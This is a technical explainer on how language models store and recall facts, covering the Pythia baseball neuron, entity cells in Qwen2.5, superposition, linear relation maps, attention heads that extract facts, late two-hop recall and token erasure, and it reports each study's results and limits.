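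A neuron like this could do its own lookup or amplify a baseball signal already in the vector. Its weights suggest that it partly amplifies. The direction it reads has a cosine similarity of 0.456 with the direction it writes, and 0.22 with the direction that raises the score for "baseball" through L16H20. In 2,560 dimensions, unrelated directions typically have a similarity near 0.02.

To see what else the neuron does, the researchers removed from its input weights the direction it writes, the direction that raises "baseball", and the direction that raises "baseball" relative to the other sports. The AUROC fell only from 0.887 to 0.83. The neuron therefore responds mostly to something other than the finished baseball signal, which could be the scrambled identities of individual players or an earlier representation of baseball along other directions.

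The researchers tried to separate these possibilities by removing from each athlete's vector everything in the span of the other athletes' vectors. The neuron still scored about 0.60 on what was left, compared with 0.5 for chance. Information shared between players could explain this score. If every baseball player's vector is a shared "baseball" direction plus a lot of noise, the other 1,500 noisy vectors may not capture that direction exactly, so some of it survives the subtraction. One of the researchers first took the score as evidence that the neuron reads information specific to each player, but they describe the experiment mainly as a warning.

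Outside the athlete data, L5N6045 responds to more than baseball. On news text it responded to baseball and somewhat to a few other sports, such as cricket. On Wikipedia it also responded to "External" in "External Links" and to " goal" in "football goalkeeping".

### Why there may be nothing inside to interpret

The researchers tried to reverse-engineer the five layers and say they mostly failed. In the next post of the series, Google DeepMind argues that the failure may have more to do with the task than with the methods. Some tasks have general rules that a model can learn from examples and apply to new cases. Pure memorisation has no such rules, so the best guess about a new case is the most common answer. For example, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers is little help in working out who Donovan Mitchell plays for.

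The argument depends on the difference between macrofeatures and microfeatures. A macrofeature, such as a vertical edge in a picture, applies to many examples and could help a model to generalise. A microfeature, such as "is Michael Jordan", picks out one example or a small cluster of closely related ones. Interpretability researchers usually explain a circuit by finding macrofeatures in its intermediate steps, but in a task of pure memorisation, no macrofeature helps to predict the answer. If one did, the model could generalise from it. The model may still carry irrelevant macrofeatures, such as "first name is George", but these don't explain how it finds an athlete's sport.

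What remains are combinations of microfeatures. Over a finite list of athletes, any neuron $n$ is exactly equal to a table of its own outputs:

$$n(x) = \sum_i n(x_i)\,[x = x_i]$$

The bracket is 1 when the input is athlete $i$ and 0 otherwise. A neuron might output 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, with a similar entry for every other athlete. The network's output is a sum of such tables, which training has adjusted until the right sport gets the highest score for each athlete. This description is accurate, but it only restates what the network does. Google DeepMind argues that no better description exists for pure memorisation, because the task has no more structure than a table.

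Some athletes' names give a clue to their sport, so recalling the sport isn't quite pure memorisation. The researchers call this memorisation with rules of thumb and compare it to English plurals, where adding "s" usually works but the plural of "child" has to be learned separately. They expect the way a model uses such rules to be interpretable, but not the way it handles exceptions. They also studied small networks that had memorised random labels for pairs of integers, and found them no easier to understand.

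Two other kinds of explanation might be possible. In one, each neuron could independently make a weak prediction, and the combined predictions could give the right answer, as in the statistical technique called bagging. The researchers doubt that this approach would be productive, because disproving one hypothesis of this type would not rule out many similar ones. The other would explain why a model gives an answer, rather than how, by tracing the answer to the training texts that influenced it.

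For this reason, the team advises treating the early layers as a black box and studying the vectors they produce. A sport can be readable from a vector, and later heads can use it, even if the lookup was messy. But without understanding the lookup, it is hard to know whether one has found all the facts that the layers add.

Google DeepMind's argument rules out useful intermediate features that many athletes share, but not a neuron devoted to one athlete. Such a neuron would be easy to interpret because it would respond strongly to only that athlete. Memorisation doesn't prevent a model from storing facts this way, but the argument gives no reason to expect it either.

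Newer work suggests that individual neurons can be more informative than researchers once assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced how Llama 3.1 8B names the capital of the state containing Dallas. An automatic method picked out 257 neurons, from which they chose 23 whose descriptions seemed meaningful. One, in layer 5, responds to various places in Texas. When they suppressed two neurons associated with Texas, the model named the capital of a different state instead. For most of 50 such questions, changing the strength of a single neuron in layer 23 made the model's top answer the state instead of its capital.

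These results don't contradict the argument about memorisation. Every question in the set goes from a city to a state to a capital, so the examples share intermediate steps that neurons can represent. How Llama stores the fact that Dallas is in Texas is a separate question. The layer-5 neuron for Texan places looks similar to Pythia's baseball neuron, because it groups many entities by a shared property. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

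### Single neurons for single entities

In neuroscience, a "grandmother cell" is a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one specific person. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for the equivalent in seven language models and called the neurons they found entity cells. They chose 200 well-known entities, including people, places, organisations and films, and put each name into prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They then recorded the activation of every MLP neuron at the last token of the name.

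Some neurons are generally more active than others, so the researchers first rescaled each activation using 399 unrelated prompts. With $z$ for the rescaled activation, a neuron's score is

$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

leaving aside a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 100. If the standard deviation rises to 5, the score falls to 20. The highest-scoring neuron in the model becomes the candidate cell for that entity.

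In Qwen2.5 7B, 99% of the candidate neurons were in layers 0 to 5 of 28, though the method searched every layer. The candidate for Barack Obama was neuron 10941 in layer 2, and most misspellings and rephrasings of his name led to the same neuron. "FBI" and its full form also shared a neuron, as did "Paris" in several scripts. These neurons therefore seem to respond to more than a particular sequence of tokens.

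The score doesn't directly measure whether a neuron is selective, because it compares an entity with unrelated prompts rather than with other entities. In the published list, Japan shares a neuron with the Empire of Japan, Madrid with Atlético de Madrid, and Troy with Helen of Troy. Each pair ends in the same word, so a neuron that responds to that word would explain the overlap. Testing whether a neuron belongs to one entity requires changing its activation and observing the effect.

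Yona and colleagues suppressed each cell by multiplying its activation by a number they lowered in steps from 1 to −3. They scored recall against the model's answers about unfamiliar names. At −3, Obama's score fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while Donald Trump's fell only to 0.996. Across the 200 entities, 131 cells passed an automatic check that suppression substantially reduced recall of the entity without destabilising the model.

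They take this as evidence that the cells are necessary for recall, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. Multiplying an activation by −3 removes the cell's contribution and also writes three times that contribution in reverse. This could cancel an identity that other neurons would have supplied without the cell. The result does show that the cell writes along a direction the model uses for that entity and not for the control.

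The pass rate was also lower than the overall figure for people's full names, which are the standard case for a multi-token embedding. In the published list, 15 of the 32 people with names of more than one word had a cell that passed, compared with 11 of the 16 people with one-word names, such as Krishna and Rumi. These numbers are small, and a one-word name can still span several tokens.

To test the effect of turning on an entity's cell, the researchers replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?" They set the vector at X to an average over entities, then turned on one entity's cell. An answer counted as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely next tokens. The researchers used only the 109 of 262 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly by that standard when given the real name.

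With just the average vector, the model got 1.8% of them right. Turning on the correct cell raised this to 63.3%, while turning on another entity's cell left it at 1.8%. Adding more high-scoring neurons made almost no difference. For each entity, the researchers chose the best of nine strengths, up to 200 times the cell's typical deviation from its average. They acknowledge that this makes the result look somewhat better than a fixed strength would, but it is unlikely to explain such a large gap on its own. The test shows that the model can use the signal from a cell turned up to many times its natural strength. It doesn't show how much the model relies on that signal when reading an ordinary sentence.

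### Where entity cells fail

An instruction-tuned version of the Qwen2.5 model had the same cell for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 cells passed the suppression check. The results were much weaker outside Qwen2.5. In Qwen3 8B, the candidates were again mostly in early layers, but suppressing and activating them had less consistent effects. In models from other developers, the candidates were typically deeper and spread over more layers.

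| Model | Passed suppression, of 200 | Then passed activation | Share of all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 131 | 75 | 37.5% |
| OLMo 7B | 37 | 23 | 11.5% |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | 33 | 12 | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |

The activation figures allow more than one neuron per entity, though in Qwen2.5 a single neuron was enough for 74 of the 75 entities. The criterion was stricter than for the questions about X, because the right neuron had to restore at least 30% of the answer's usual probability and clearly outperform both controls. OLMo did best of the other four models, but suppressing a neuron in it also affected recall of the control entity, so it did not separate entities as cleanly as Qwen2.5.

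Yona and colleagues suggest that differences in training data might be the cause, but they haven't tested this. The scoring method could also be a cause. It ranks neurons one at a time, so it would miss an entity that a model represents with a combination of neurons, none of which stands out. The results in Llama and Mistral could therefore mean either that knowledge about an entity is spread out or that the method picked the wrong neurons.

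### Do the two studies conflict?

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the researchers were looking for different things. The baseball neuron in Pythia responds to many athletes and helps retrieve one fact about each, while the Obama neuron in Qwen2.5 responds to one man and gives access to several facts about him. A model could contain both kinds, so finding one isn't evidence against the other.

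Some neurons may also specialise in a type of fact, such as a person's occupation. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for these, and for neurons tied to categories of things. Deactivating 3,000 category neurons greatly reduced accuracy on Pokémon, superheroes and stars. But in the larger of two models, accuracy on people in general hardly changed, and accuracy on presidents improved. Deactivating more neurons reduced accuracy further, which suggests that knowledge about a category is spread over a very large number of neurons.

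The two studies come closest to disagreeing on the nine facts about Michael Jordan. If Pythia had a strong Michael Jordan neuron in layers 2 to 6, ablating it should have hurt all nine facts, so it would have stood out in every scatter plot and raised the correlations. The neuron could have been in layer 1 instead, but removing that layer's whole MLP output lowered accuracy across the athletes by only about four percentage points. Layer 0 processes only one token at a time, so it can't recognise a full name.

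Pythia's knowledge about Michael Jordan therefore probably doesn't all depend on a single neuron. Google DeepMind could have missed a weaker cell, because it set each neuron to its average, a much gentler change than multiplying it by −3. The result for one athlete is also weak evidence about the others. Yona and colleagues didn't test Pythia, and Michael Jordan wasn't among their 200 entities. The cells rarely passed both tests in Llama and Mistral, so it would not be surprising if Pythia lacked them too.

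Even in Qwen2.5, an entity cell doesn't necessarily do the lookup by itself. It might write Obama's spouse, party and birthplace directly into the vector, as in single-step detokenization. Or it might write only something like "this is Barack Obama", and many neurons in later layers would then supply the facts, which would be closer to hash and lookup. Yona and colleagues favour the second explanation and describe the cells as access points to facts stored elsewhere. Their experiments can't confirm it, because every later layer was still running when they turned a cell on. Probing the vector immediately after the cell's layer, before later MLPs had added anything, would show which facts it already contained.

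## How can one vector hold many facts, and how do later layers pick one?

By the end of the lookup, the vector at " Jordan" may hold the man's sport, his team and his nationality, along with the tokens of his name. If each fact has its own direction, the vector is a weighted sum,

$$r = \sum_i a_i d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction for fact $i$, scaled to length 1, and $a_i$ is the fact's strength. A later layer can read the first fact by taking the dot product with $d_1$:

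$$d_1 \cdot r = a_1 + \sum_{i \neq 1} a_i\,(d_1 \cdot d_i)$$

The first term is the fact itself, and the sum is interference from everything else in the vector.

### What superposition costs

Perpendicular directions wouldn't interfere at all, but Pythia 2.8B's 2,560 dimensions have room for only 2,560 of them. A model that needs more has to let its directions overlap, which is superposition. The overlap can be small, about ±0.02 for two random directions, as with the scrambled names. If the vector holds a hundred other facts, each with strength 1, their overlaps partly cancel and leave noise of about

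$$\sqrt{100} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{2560}} \approx 0.2$$

The reading is then about 1 if the fact is present and about 0 if it isn't, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 is 2.5 standard deviations from either value, so a layer using it would misread the fact less than 1% of the time.

The noise depends on how many facts the vector holds at once, not on how many the model has learned. It would match the signal only if the vector held about 2,560 facts at once. The noise also depends on strength, so a single unrelated component with strength 10 adds as much noise as all hundred facts.

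Reading out a yes-or-no answer is also easier than choosing among many answers. The right answer would almost always score highest among three sports. If there were 10,000 possible answers, the highest-scoring wrong one would typically reach about 0.76 by chance, and it would outscore the right one roughly one time in eight.

These figures are only a rough guide, since the directions in a trained model aren't random. Training could push apart the directions of facts that often occur together. It could also let "basketball" and "NBA" overlap, which would do little harm because most people with one attribute have the other.

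### How many dimensions do the facts need?

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, studied this question in a simplified setting. They consider $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, such as birthplace and occupation, and give each subject and each relation a single token. Every relation pairs the subjects with answers at random, one to one, and all relations share the same pool of $N$ answers. They prove that a transformer with one layer can recall all $N \times R$ facts without error if its vectors have

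$$d = 6R \log N + 1$$

dimensions and the width of its MLP is proportional to $R \log N$. Because of the logarithm, going from a thousand subjects to a million only doubles the main term. Doubling the number of relations doubles it as well.

The proof constructs such a model. Each subject's embedding consists of $R$ blocks, one for each relation, and each block contains a code for the answer. The MLP receives all the blocks together with the relation in the question, and lets only the matching block through. A neuron can act as this kind of gate by computing

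$$\max\big(0,\; x - C(1 - q)\big)$$

where $x$ is one coordinate of a block, $q$ is 1 if the question is about that block's relation and 0 otherwise, and $C$ is larger than any value of $x$. The neuron outputs 0 when the question is about something else, and passes on $x$ (if positive) when it isn't. Ravfogel and colleagues also prove a version with no MLP, in which $R$ attention heads do the selecting.

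The construction moves the facts from the MLP to the embedding table, and the total number of parameters is similar. "Michael Jordan" has no row in that table, so a real model would have to compute the vector in its early layers, and the facts would have to come from the weights there. The theorem helps explain why a multi-token embedding would be useful, since a small mechanism can pick out any fact once the vector exists, but it doesn't explain how a model could build the vector with few parameters.

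The theorem also assumes facts without the patterns found in real language, where many athletes share a sport and a person's birthplace is a good clue to their native language. It proves only that suitable weights exist, so Ravfogel and colleagues trained small models to see whether they would learn a similar solution. With 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations, models with trainable embeddings memorised every fact once they had 128 dimensions. Models with fixed random embeddings needed at least 512 dimensions for 16 relations.

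The researchers then froze a trained model, invented a new set of facts and gave the subjects new embeddings that encoded those facts. The model answered many questions about the new facts correctly without further training. Its MLP had evidently learned to select facts from the vector rather than store the original ones itself.

Interference appeared when the models had too few dimensions. With 24 to 48 dimensions and 16 relations, between 78% and 84% of the errors were correct answers to a different question about the same subject. Random guessing would produce such an error 0.37% of the time.

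For real language models, Ravfogel and colleagues have only correlational evidence. They trained linear probes on the last token of names in five open models to pick the first token of the answer from the entire vocabulary. They scored the probes by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 when the right token ranks first, 0.5 when it ranks second, and so on. At the best layer, the average was 0.69 for facts about people and 0.44 for facts about films.

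The best layer was usually 50–80% of the way through the model, much later than the 10–20% where multi-token embeddings are supposed to form. The two findings may be compatible, because choosing from a whole vocabulary is harder than choosing among three sports. Even for sports, accuracy in Pythia kept improving after layer 6. But the result suggests many facts aren't fully readable right after the early layers.

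### When the relation and the subject reach the answer

To complete "Beats Music is owned by", a model has to combine the company with the relation, ownership. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva and colleagues tested when each reaches the final position, where the model predicts "Apple". They used about 1,200 prompts that GPT-2 completed correctly and a similar number for GPT-J.

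For each prompt, they stopped the final position from attending to certain tokens over a window of layers (9 of 48 in GPT-2 and 5 of 28 in GPT-J). They set the attention scores for those tokens to minus infinity, which makes the attention weights zero. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens reduced it by 35–45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. The final position therefore receives the relation first and information about the subject later. The order was the same when the relation came before the subject in the prompt.

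The experiment finds direct paths that matter but can miss indirect ones. Information about Beats Music could move to "owned" in an early layer and from there to the final position, and blocking attention to the subject in later layers wouldn't stop it. Geva and colleagues blocked attention in several layers at a time to reduce this problem.

They also tested which components build the subject's vector by setting the MLP or attention outputs of ten consecutive layers to zero at the subject's last token. In GPT-2, removing early MLP outputs reduced the vector's attributes rate (the share of its top 50 vocabulary words that relate to the subject) by about 88%. Removing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%. This agrees with the MLP lookup in Pythia, but other model families may differ. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early MLPs matter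 most in GPT-type models, while recall in Qwen-type models depends more on attention. This is a little surprising because Yona and colleagues found their clearest entity cells in the early MLP layers of a Qwen model.

To find out what extracts the answer, Geva and colleagues converted the output of each attention layer at the final position into vocabulary words. For 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the top word in at least one layer was the model's eventual answer, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The attention figure fell to 30.2% when the final position couldn't attend to the subject. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector when it was extracted, so the attention heads did more than copy the most prominent word.

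Some heads also seem to store facts. In 30.2% of GPT-2's extractions and 39.3% of GPT-J's, the weights of at least one head, applied to a token of the subject's name, ranked the answer among the top ten words. Part of the lookup may therefore happen during extraction, in which case the vector doesn't need to hold the complete fact. The test is approximate because it applied the heads' weights to plain token embeddings, while heads in the running model receive vectors that earlier layers have changed.

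### Relations as linear maps

An attention head that always attends to the same token is a linear map, so the whole step from subject to answer might be nearly linear too. Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested this for 47 relations, such as "plays the instrument". If $s$ is the vector at the subject's last token and $o$ is the final-layer vector from which the model predicts the answer, their approximation for relation $r$ is

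$$o \approx \beta W_r s + b_r$$

The matrix $W_r$ gives how much each coordinate of $o$ changes when a coordinate of $s$ changes slightly. The researchers calculated it from the model, averaging over eight examples such as Miles Davis and the trumpet. The vector $b_r$ is a constant for the relation, and $\beta$ is a number above 1 that corrects for the slopes in $W_r$, which are generally too shallow.

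They then applied the map to new subjects, mostly in GPT-J, using only facts that the model got right, and checked whether it gave the same first token as the full model. For almost half of the relations, the map matched the model on more than 60% of subjects. It did much worse when applied to token embeddings, so it depends on what the early layers add to the subject's vector.

None of the linear methods that Hernandez and colleagues tried worked for the relation between a company and its CEO. Agreement never exceeded 6%, although GPT-J could name the CEOs of 69 companies. The other relations that failed most clearly also tended to have people or companies as answers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the model may be unable to encode such a large set of possible answers linearly in a single layer. The interference arithmetic is consistent with this, since interference is much more likely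 to cause an error among 10,000 candidates than among three. But eight examples may also be too few to estimate a linear map when nearly every subject has a different answer. Ravfogel and colleagues trained their probes on more examples and achieved a mean reciprocal rank of 0.58 for facts about companies. That average covers several relations, so it doesn't show whether a company's CEO can be read linearly.

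A good linear approximation could still be a coincidence, so the researchers used it to change the model's answers. They inverted the map to calculate how to alter the vector for Miles Davis so that the map would give "guitar" instead of "trumpet", then put the altered vector into the model and checked its answer. For selected relations, these edits worked about as well as replacing the entire vector with a guitarist's. Relations with more accurate maps tended to be easier to edit, with a correlation of 0.84 when the researchers chose each relation's settings to make the edits work best.

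The maps work better at some layers than at others. The map for the sport a person plays was accurate on vectors from layers 7 to 17 of GPT-J's 28, but its accuracy fell steeply after that. The decline disappeared when the prompt listed each name with the sport directly after it, as in "Roger Federer tennis". Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the later layers normally replace facts about the person with information about the next word, which in that prompt is the sport.

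The maps can also show facts that are missing from the model's output. The researchers wrote a false sentence twice in each prompt, such as "The capital of England is Oslo", and had GPT-J complete it a third time. On nearly 12,000 such prompts, the model's top prediction was the true answer 2% of the time. A relation map applied to the last mention of the subject gave the true answer for 54% of the prompts.

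### Heads that fetch a fact nobody asked for

A linear map summarises the result of extraction but doesn't show which components perform it. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) examined the components directly, mainly in Pythia 2.8B, with prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They measured how much each attention head raised the score of each possible answer, and split this effect by the tokens the head attended to.

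They call a head a subject head for a given relation if at least ten times as much of its effect on the correct answer comes from the subject's tokens as from the relation's. Each subject head extracts a particular kind of fact about the subject it attends to. L22H17, the head that mattered mainly for basketball players in the athlete study, extracts "basketball" but no other sport. Subject heads often do this even when the prompt asks for something else. After "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still adds considerably to the score for "basketball".

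Relation heads are the reverse. They attend mostly to words such as "country" and raise the scores of many countries, with little regard to the subject. Mixed heads do some of both, and the MLP layers at the final position raise the scores of many answers of the right type. The correct answer wins because it is the one that all these contributions have in common. With invented numbers, the Colosseum example might look like this:

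| Contribution to the score | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the subject | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| From the relation | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The model needs both sources, because the subject alone doesn't distinguish Italy from Rome and the relation alone doesn't distinguish Italy from Spain. Chughtai and colleagues found that the model's top predictions include wrong answers of both types. They suggest that adding up several simple circuits is easier for a model than using one precise circuit that takes more steps. The athlete study missed most of the relation's contribution because it compared only the scores of three sports.

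This differs from an account in which the relation works as a query that retrieves only the relevant fact, though real models probably do both. Some subject heads depend on the relation indirectly, because it affects where they attend. Mixed heads favour the correct answer even in the information they take from the relation's tokens. The evidence comes from a small set of handwritten prompts. Preliminary results suggested that relation heads in larger models depend more on the subject.

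More recent work also finds that information about the relation is spread over many heads. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained linear probes to identify the relation between two entities just before a model named the second one. In Llama 3.1 8B, with five relations to choose from and five training examples of each, probes on the separate outputs of the heads were 91% accurate, compared with 87% for probes on the combined attention output. Accuracy fell to 65% when the probes used only what each head had taken from the last token of the first entity. Chance was 20%, so the heads do take some information about the relation from that token, as one would expect if they fetch particular kinds of fact, but much of the information comes from other tokens.

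Some relations were much easier to identify than others. With 16 relations to choose from, the probes had an F1 score (which penalises both false alarms and misses) of 99% for a star's constellation and 40% for "part of". They did worse on relations with many possible answers and on those whose entities are usually connected in other ways too, as a capital is also located in its country. Popovič and Färber suggest that several relations may overlap in the same vector, as superposition would predict. They haven't tested this, and they note that generic relations may be harder for the model itself to recognise. Their probes also identify the relation rather than the answer, so the result is at most analogous to the failure of linear maps for CEOs.

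### When the entity's vector forms too late

Later layers can extract a fact only if it is already in the vector. In Pythia 2.8B, MLP layers 2 to 6 do most of the fact lookup. If a model didn't work out who a text is about until layer 10, those layers would already have run, and the model couldn't apply them to the new vector in the same pass.

Two-step questions can cause this problem. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model must first identify John Lennon, whose name isn't in the prompt, and then recall a fact about him. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied such questions in six Llama and Pythia models. They excluded cases where the model could guess the answer from part of the question, such as "The spouse of Imagine is".

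They used Patchscopes to find where each name first became readable. When the models answered correctly, the vector at "Imagine" produced the intermediate name (here, John Lennon) in 46% to 75% of cases, depending on the model. In the five models with 32 to 40 layers, this happened at layers 5 to 9 on average. The final answer, Yoko Ono in the example, became readable at the last token around layers 14 to 17. As with any use of Patchscopes, the decoder may have supplied some of these names from its own knowledge, but that is less likely to explain the order in which the names appeared.

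The second step therefore happens in later layers than the first, and those layers may not contain the fact it needs. To test this, the researchers took questions that a model got wrong even though it could answer each step separately. They copied a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one at the same position and let the model continue, so the early layers processed it again. For 32% to 66% of these questions, depending on the model and the position, at least one copy produced the right answer.

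These percentages are upper limits on what the method could achieve, because the researchers tried every pair of layers and counted a success if any pair worked. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs, so some successes may be luck. The timing evidence is mixed. In four of the six models, the intermediate name appeared later on average in the questions the model got wrong, but in the other two it appeared slightly earlier. Biran and colleagues conclude that resolving the name late is a likely cause of failure, and say that other pathways probably exist.

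Ravfogel and colleagues give theoretical constructions for answering a question with $k$ steps in a single pass. These need either an MLP wide enough to store all the facts, which the model can use again at each layer, or vectors whose dimension grows as $R^k \log N$, where $R$ is the number of relations. With ten relations, going from one step to three multiplies that dimension by 100. If the model writes down each intermediate answer, the dimension needed stays close to that for a single step, because each answer becomes a new input token and passes through the early layers again.

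Pictures of entities can cause the same delay. Many vision-language models combine an existing language model with an image encoder and an adapter that converts the encoder's output into vectors the language model can read. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) asked 14 vision-language models factual questions about something in a picture, counting only pictures whose subject the model had correctly identified. They then asked the same questions in text, using the subject's name instead of the picture. For the five models trained on images from the start, they gave the text questions to the same model, and for the other nine, to the original language model. Eleven of the 14 models did worse with the picture.

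The researchers trained linear probes at every layer to see when the models recognised what was in a picture. In three models of the LLaVA family, which use adapters and had comparatively little training on images, the probes performed poorly until the middle-to-late layers. In Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which lost little or no accuracy with pictures, the probes performed well from the start. Qwen2.5-VL also uses an adapter, so having an adapter isn't enough to cause the delay. Venhoff and colleagues think Qwen2.5-VL's much more extensive training on images made the difference.

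To test the explanation, they copied early MLP outputs from the original language model, which had read the entity's name, into the LLaVA models. For each model, they used 100 questions that it had answered incorrectly and the language model had answered correctly. The copied outputs restored 35% of the lost accuracy on average. Copying them to random positions restored 16%, and copying the model's own later vectors back into earlier layers restored 13%.

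This is good evidence that later layers can use the missing facts once something supplies them. But the comparison with random positions is slightly biased towards a positive result, because the researchers chose the position that seemed most likely to move the model towards the language model's answer. Most of the loss also remained. Training on images had changed the LLaVA models' own weights, so the copied outputs may no longer have suited their later layers.

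If late recognition is the cause, having the model reason in words before it answers should help, since any name it writes becomes ordinary text. Venhoff and colleagues tried this with all 14 models, and the table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of them.

| Model | Name in text | Picture | Name in text, with reasoning | Picture, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 30 | 19 | 35 | 18 |
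| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
| Pixtral 12B | 41 | 36 | 45 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |

Reasoning helped most models more with a picture than with the name, as the explanation predicts. But Gemma 3 also gained more with pictures, even though it recognises them early and had lost no accuracy to begin with, so some of the improvement must have another cause. The smallest LLaVA model didn't benefit at all, which Venhoff and colleagues attribute to its answers being less structured when it is asked to reason.

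## Can the full name be recovered from its last token?

If the vector at " Jordan" represents Michael Jordan, it might contain his name as well as his sport. Two studies tested this, and their results seem to conflict. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* reports that linear probes at a name's last position stop being able to identify the name's tokens within the first few layers. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, put last-token vectors back into a model and had it write the name. The best models reproduced up to 65% of the names exactly.

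### What the vector contains in principle

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that two different prompts almost surely give different last-token vectors, so in a strict mathematical sense no information about the prompt is lost. Their proof treats the distance between the two vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is smooth enough that it must be zero either for all weights or only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. At least one setting of the weights gives the two prompts different vectors, which rules out the first case. Models start from random weights and training doesn't move them into the zero-volume set, so the probability that the two vectors coincide is zero. The researchers also compared billions of pairs of prompts in six models and found no two vectors within $10^{-6}$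 of each other.

The theorem also applies to nonsense strings and untrained models, so it isn't evidence that a model treats a name as a unit. It also doesn't give a practical way to recover the text from one vector. The recovery algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues starts at the first token, tries candidates until one reproduces the vector at that position, and then moves on to the next. It therefore needs the vector at "Michael", which directly reveals that token. They leave recovery from the last vector alone to future work, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also uses the vectors at all positions. How easily a probe, or the model itself, can get the name from its last token still has to be tested.

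### Probes for the neighbouring tokens

Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes at every layer of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, with separate probes to identify the current token, the next token and each of the three previous tokens. Each probe's possible outputs were the model's whole vocabulary, which has 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 and 128,000 in Llama 3. They trained the probes on 428,000 tokens of ordinary text from the Pile, a large public collection. They tested them on CounterFact, a dataset of simple factual statements such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica", using the 5,063 prompts that Llama 2 completed correctly.

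At the last token of a name, the probes' accuracy on the current and preceding tokens fell sharply in the early layers. The researchers chose to measure this fall over layers 1 to 9 of 32. They saw no such fall at the other tokens in the same prompts. In general text, accuracy also fell with depth, but gradually.

The loss appeared in names of two or three tokens, but at single-token names the probes identified the preceding token nearly 100% of the time. The loss was also much smaller at the first and middle tokens of longer names than at the last. This pattern is what one would expect if the loss accompanies the combining of tokens. The same pattern appeared at the last tokens of 80,606 multi-token words, such as "intermittent", from Wikipedia. Llama 3 gave similar results for names and words.

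Too little training on names probably doesn't explain the probes' lower accuracy at the last token, because it should have hurt accuracy at the first and middle tokens too. Feucht and colleagues also counted how often the test sequences occurred in the probes' training text. The median was zero both for names and for other sequences, so names weren't at a special disadvantage.

They call the effect token erasure and suggest that the model overwrites " Star" and " Wars" as it forms a representation of *Star Wars*. To overwrite the token information, some layer would have to cancel it by writing its negative. Alternatively, the layers might add so much other information that the probe can no longer pick the tokens out. Either explanation would account for the probe's falling accuracy. Pythia's vectors for athletes still had much of the structure of a sum of first name and surname after layer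 6, which suggests that little had been cancelled there. Both results could be right, since they come from different models and different measures.

### The erasure score

If a model erases tokens when it forms a unit, the erasure might show which units it knows. Feucht and colleagues built a score for any sequence of $n$ tokens running from position $p$ to position $q$:

$$\psi = \frac{D_0(q) + \sum_{t=p}^{q} \big[\, s_1(t)\, D_1(t) + s_2(t)\, D_2(t) \,\big]}{2n+1}$$

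Two probes read the vector at position $t$, one at layer 1 and one at layer 9, and each predicts the token $k$ places earlier. $D_k(t)$ is the probability the layer-1 probe gives to the correct token minus the probability the layer-9 probe gives it, so $D_0(q)$ measures the drop for the last token itself. The sign $s_k(t)$ is $+1$ if the predicted token belongs to the sequence and $-1$ if it comes before the sequence starts.

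The score for the two-token name in "played with Michael Jordan" has five terms. It rises if " Jordan" and " Michael" become harder to read at the position of " Jordan", and falls if " with" becomes harder to read there or if " with" and " played" become harder to read at " Michael". The terms that lower the score help locate the start of a unit, since a fragment such as "g|ary" from "Calgary" loses points when information about the preceding "Cal" fades.

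If both tokens of the name faded completely and nothing else changed, the score would be 2/5, or 0.4. But the two-token sequence "storm" scores 0.716 in Llama 2, one of the highest scores for that model. The formula allows a two-token sequence to exceed 0.4 only if the tokens before it became easier to read between layers 1 and 9. The highest scores therefore reflect both erasure and a contrast between the sequence and the text before it.

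The researchers used the score to divide 500 Wikipedia articles into segments, always taking the highest-scoring sequence that didn't overlap with one already chosen. The multi-token segments that occurred more than once became the model's implicit vocabulary.

| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences recovered | 1,808 | 892 |
| Of these, multi-token words | 30.6% | 4.4% |
| Of these, multi-token names | 14.3% | 1.0% |
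| Share of all multi-token words found | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| Share of all multi-token names found | 1.6% | under 0.1% |

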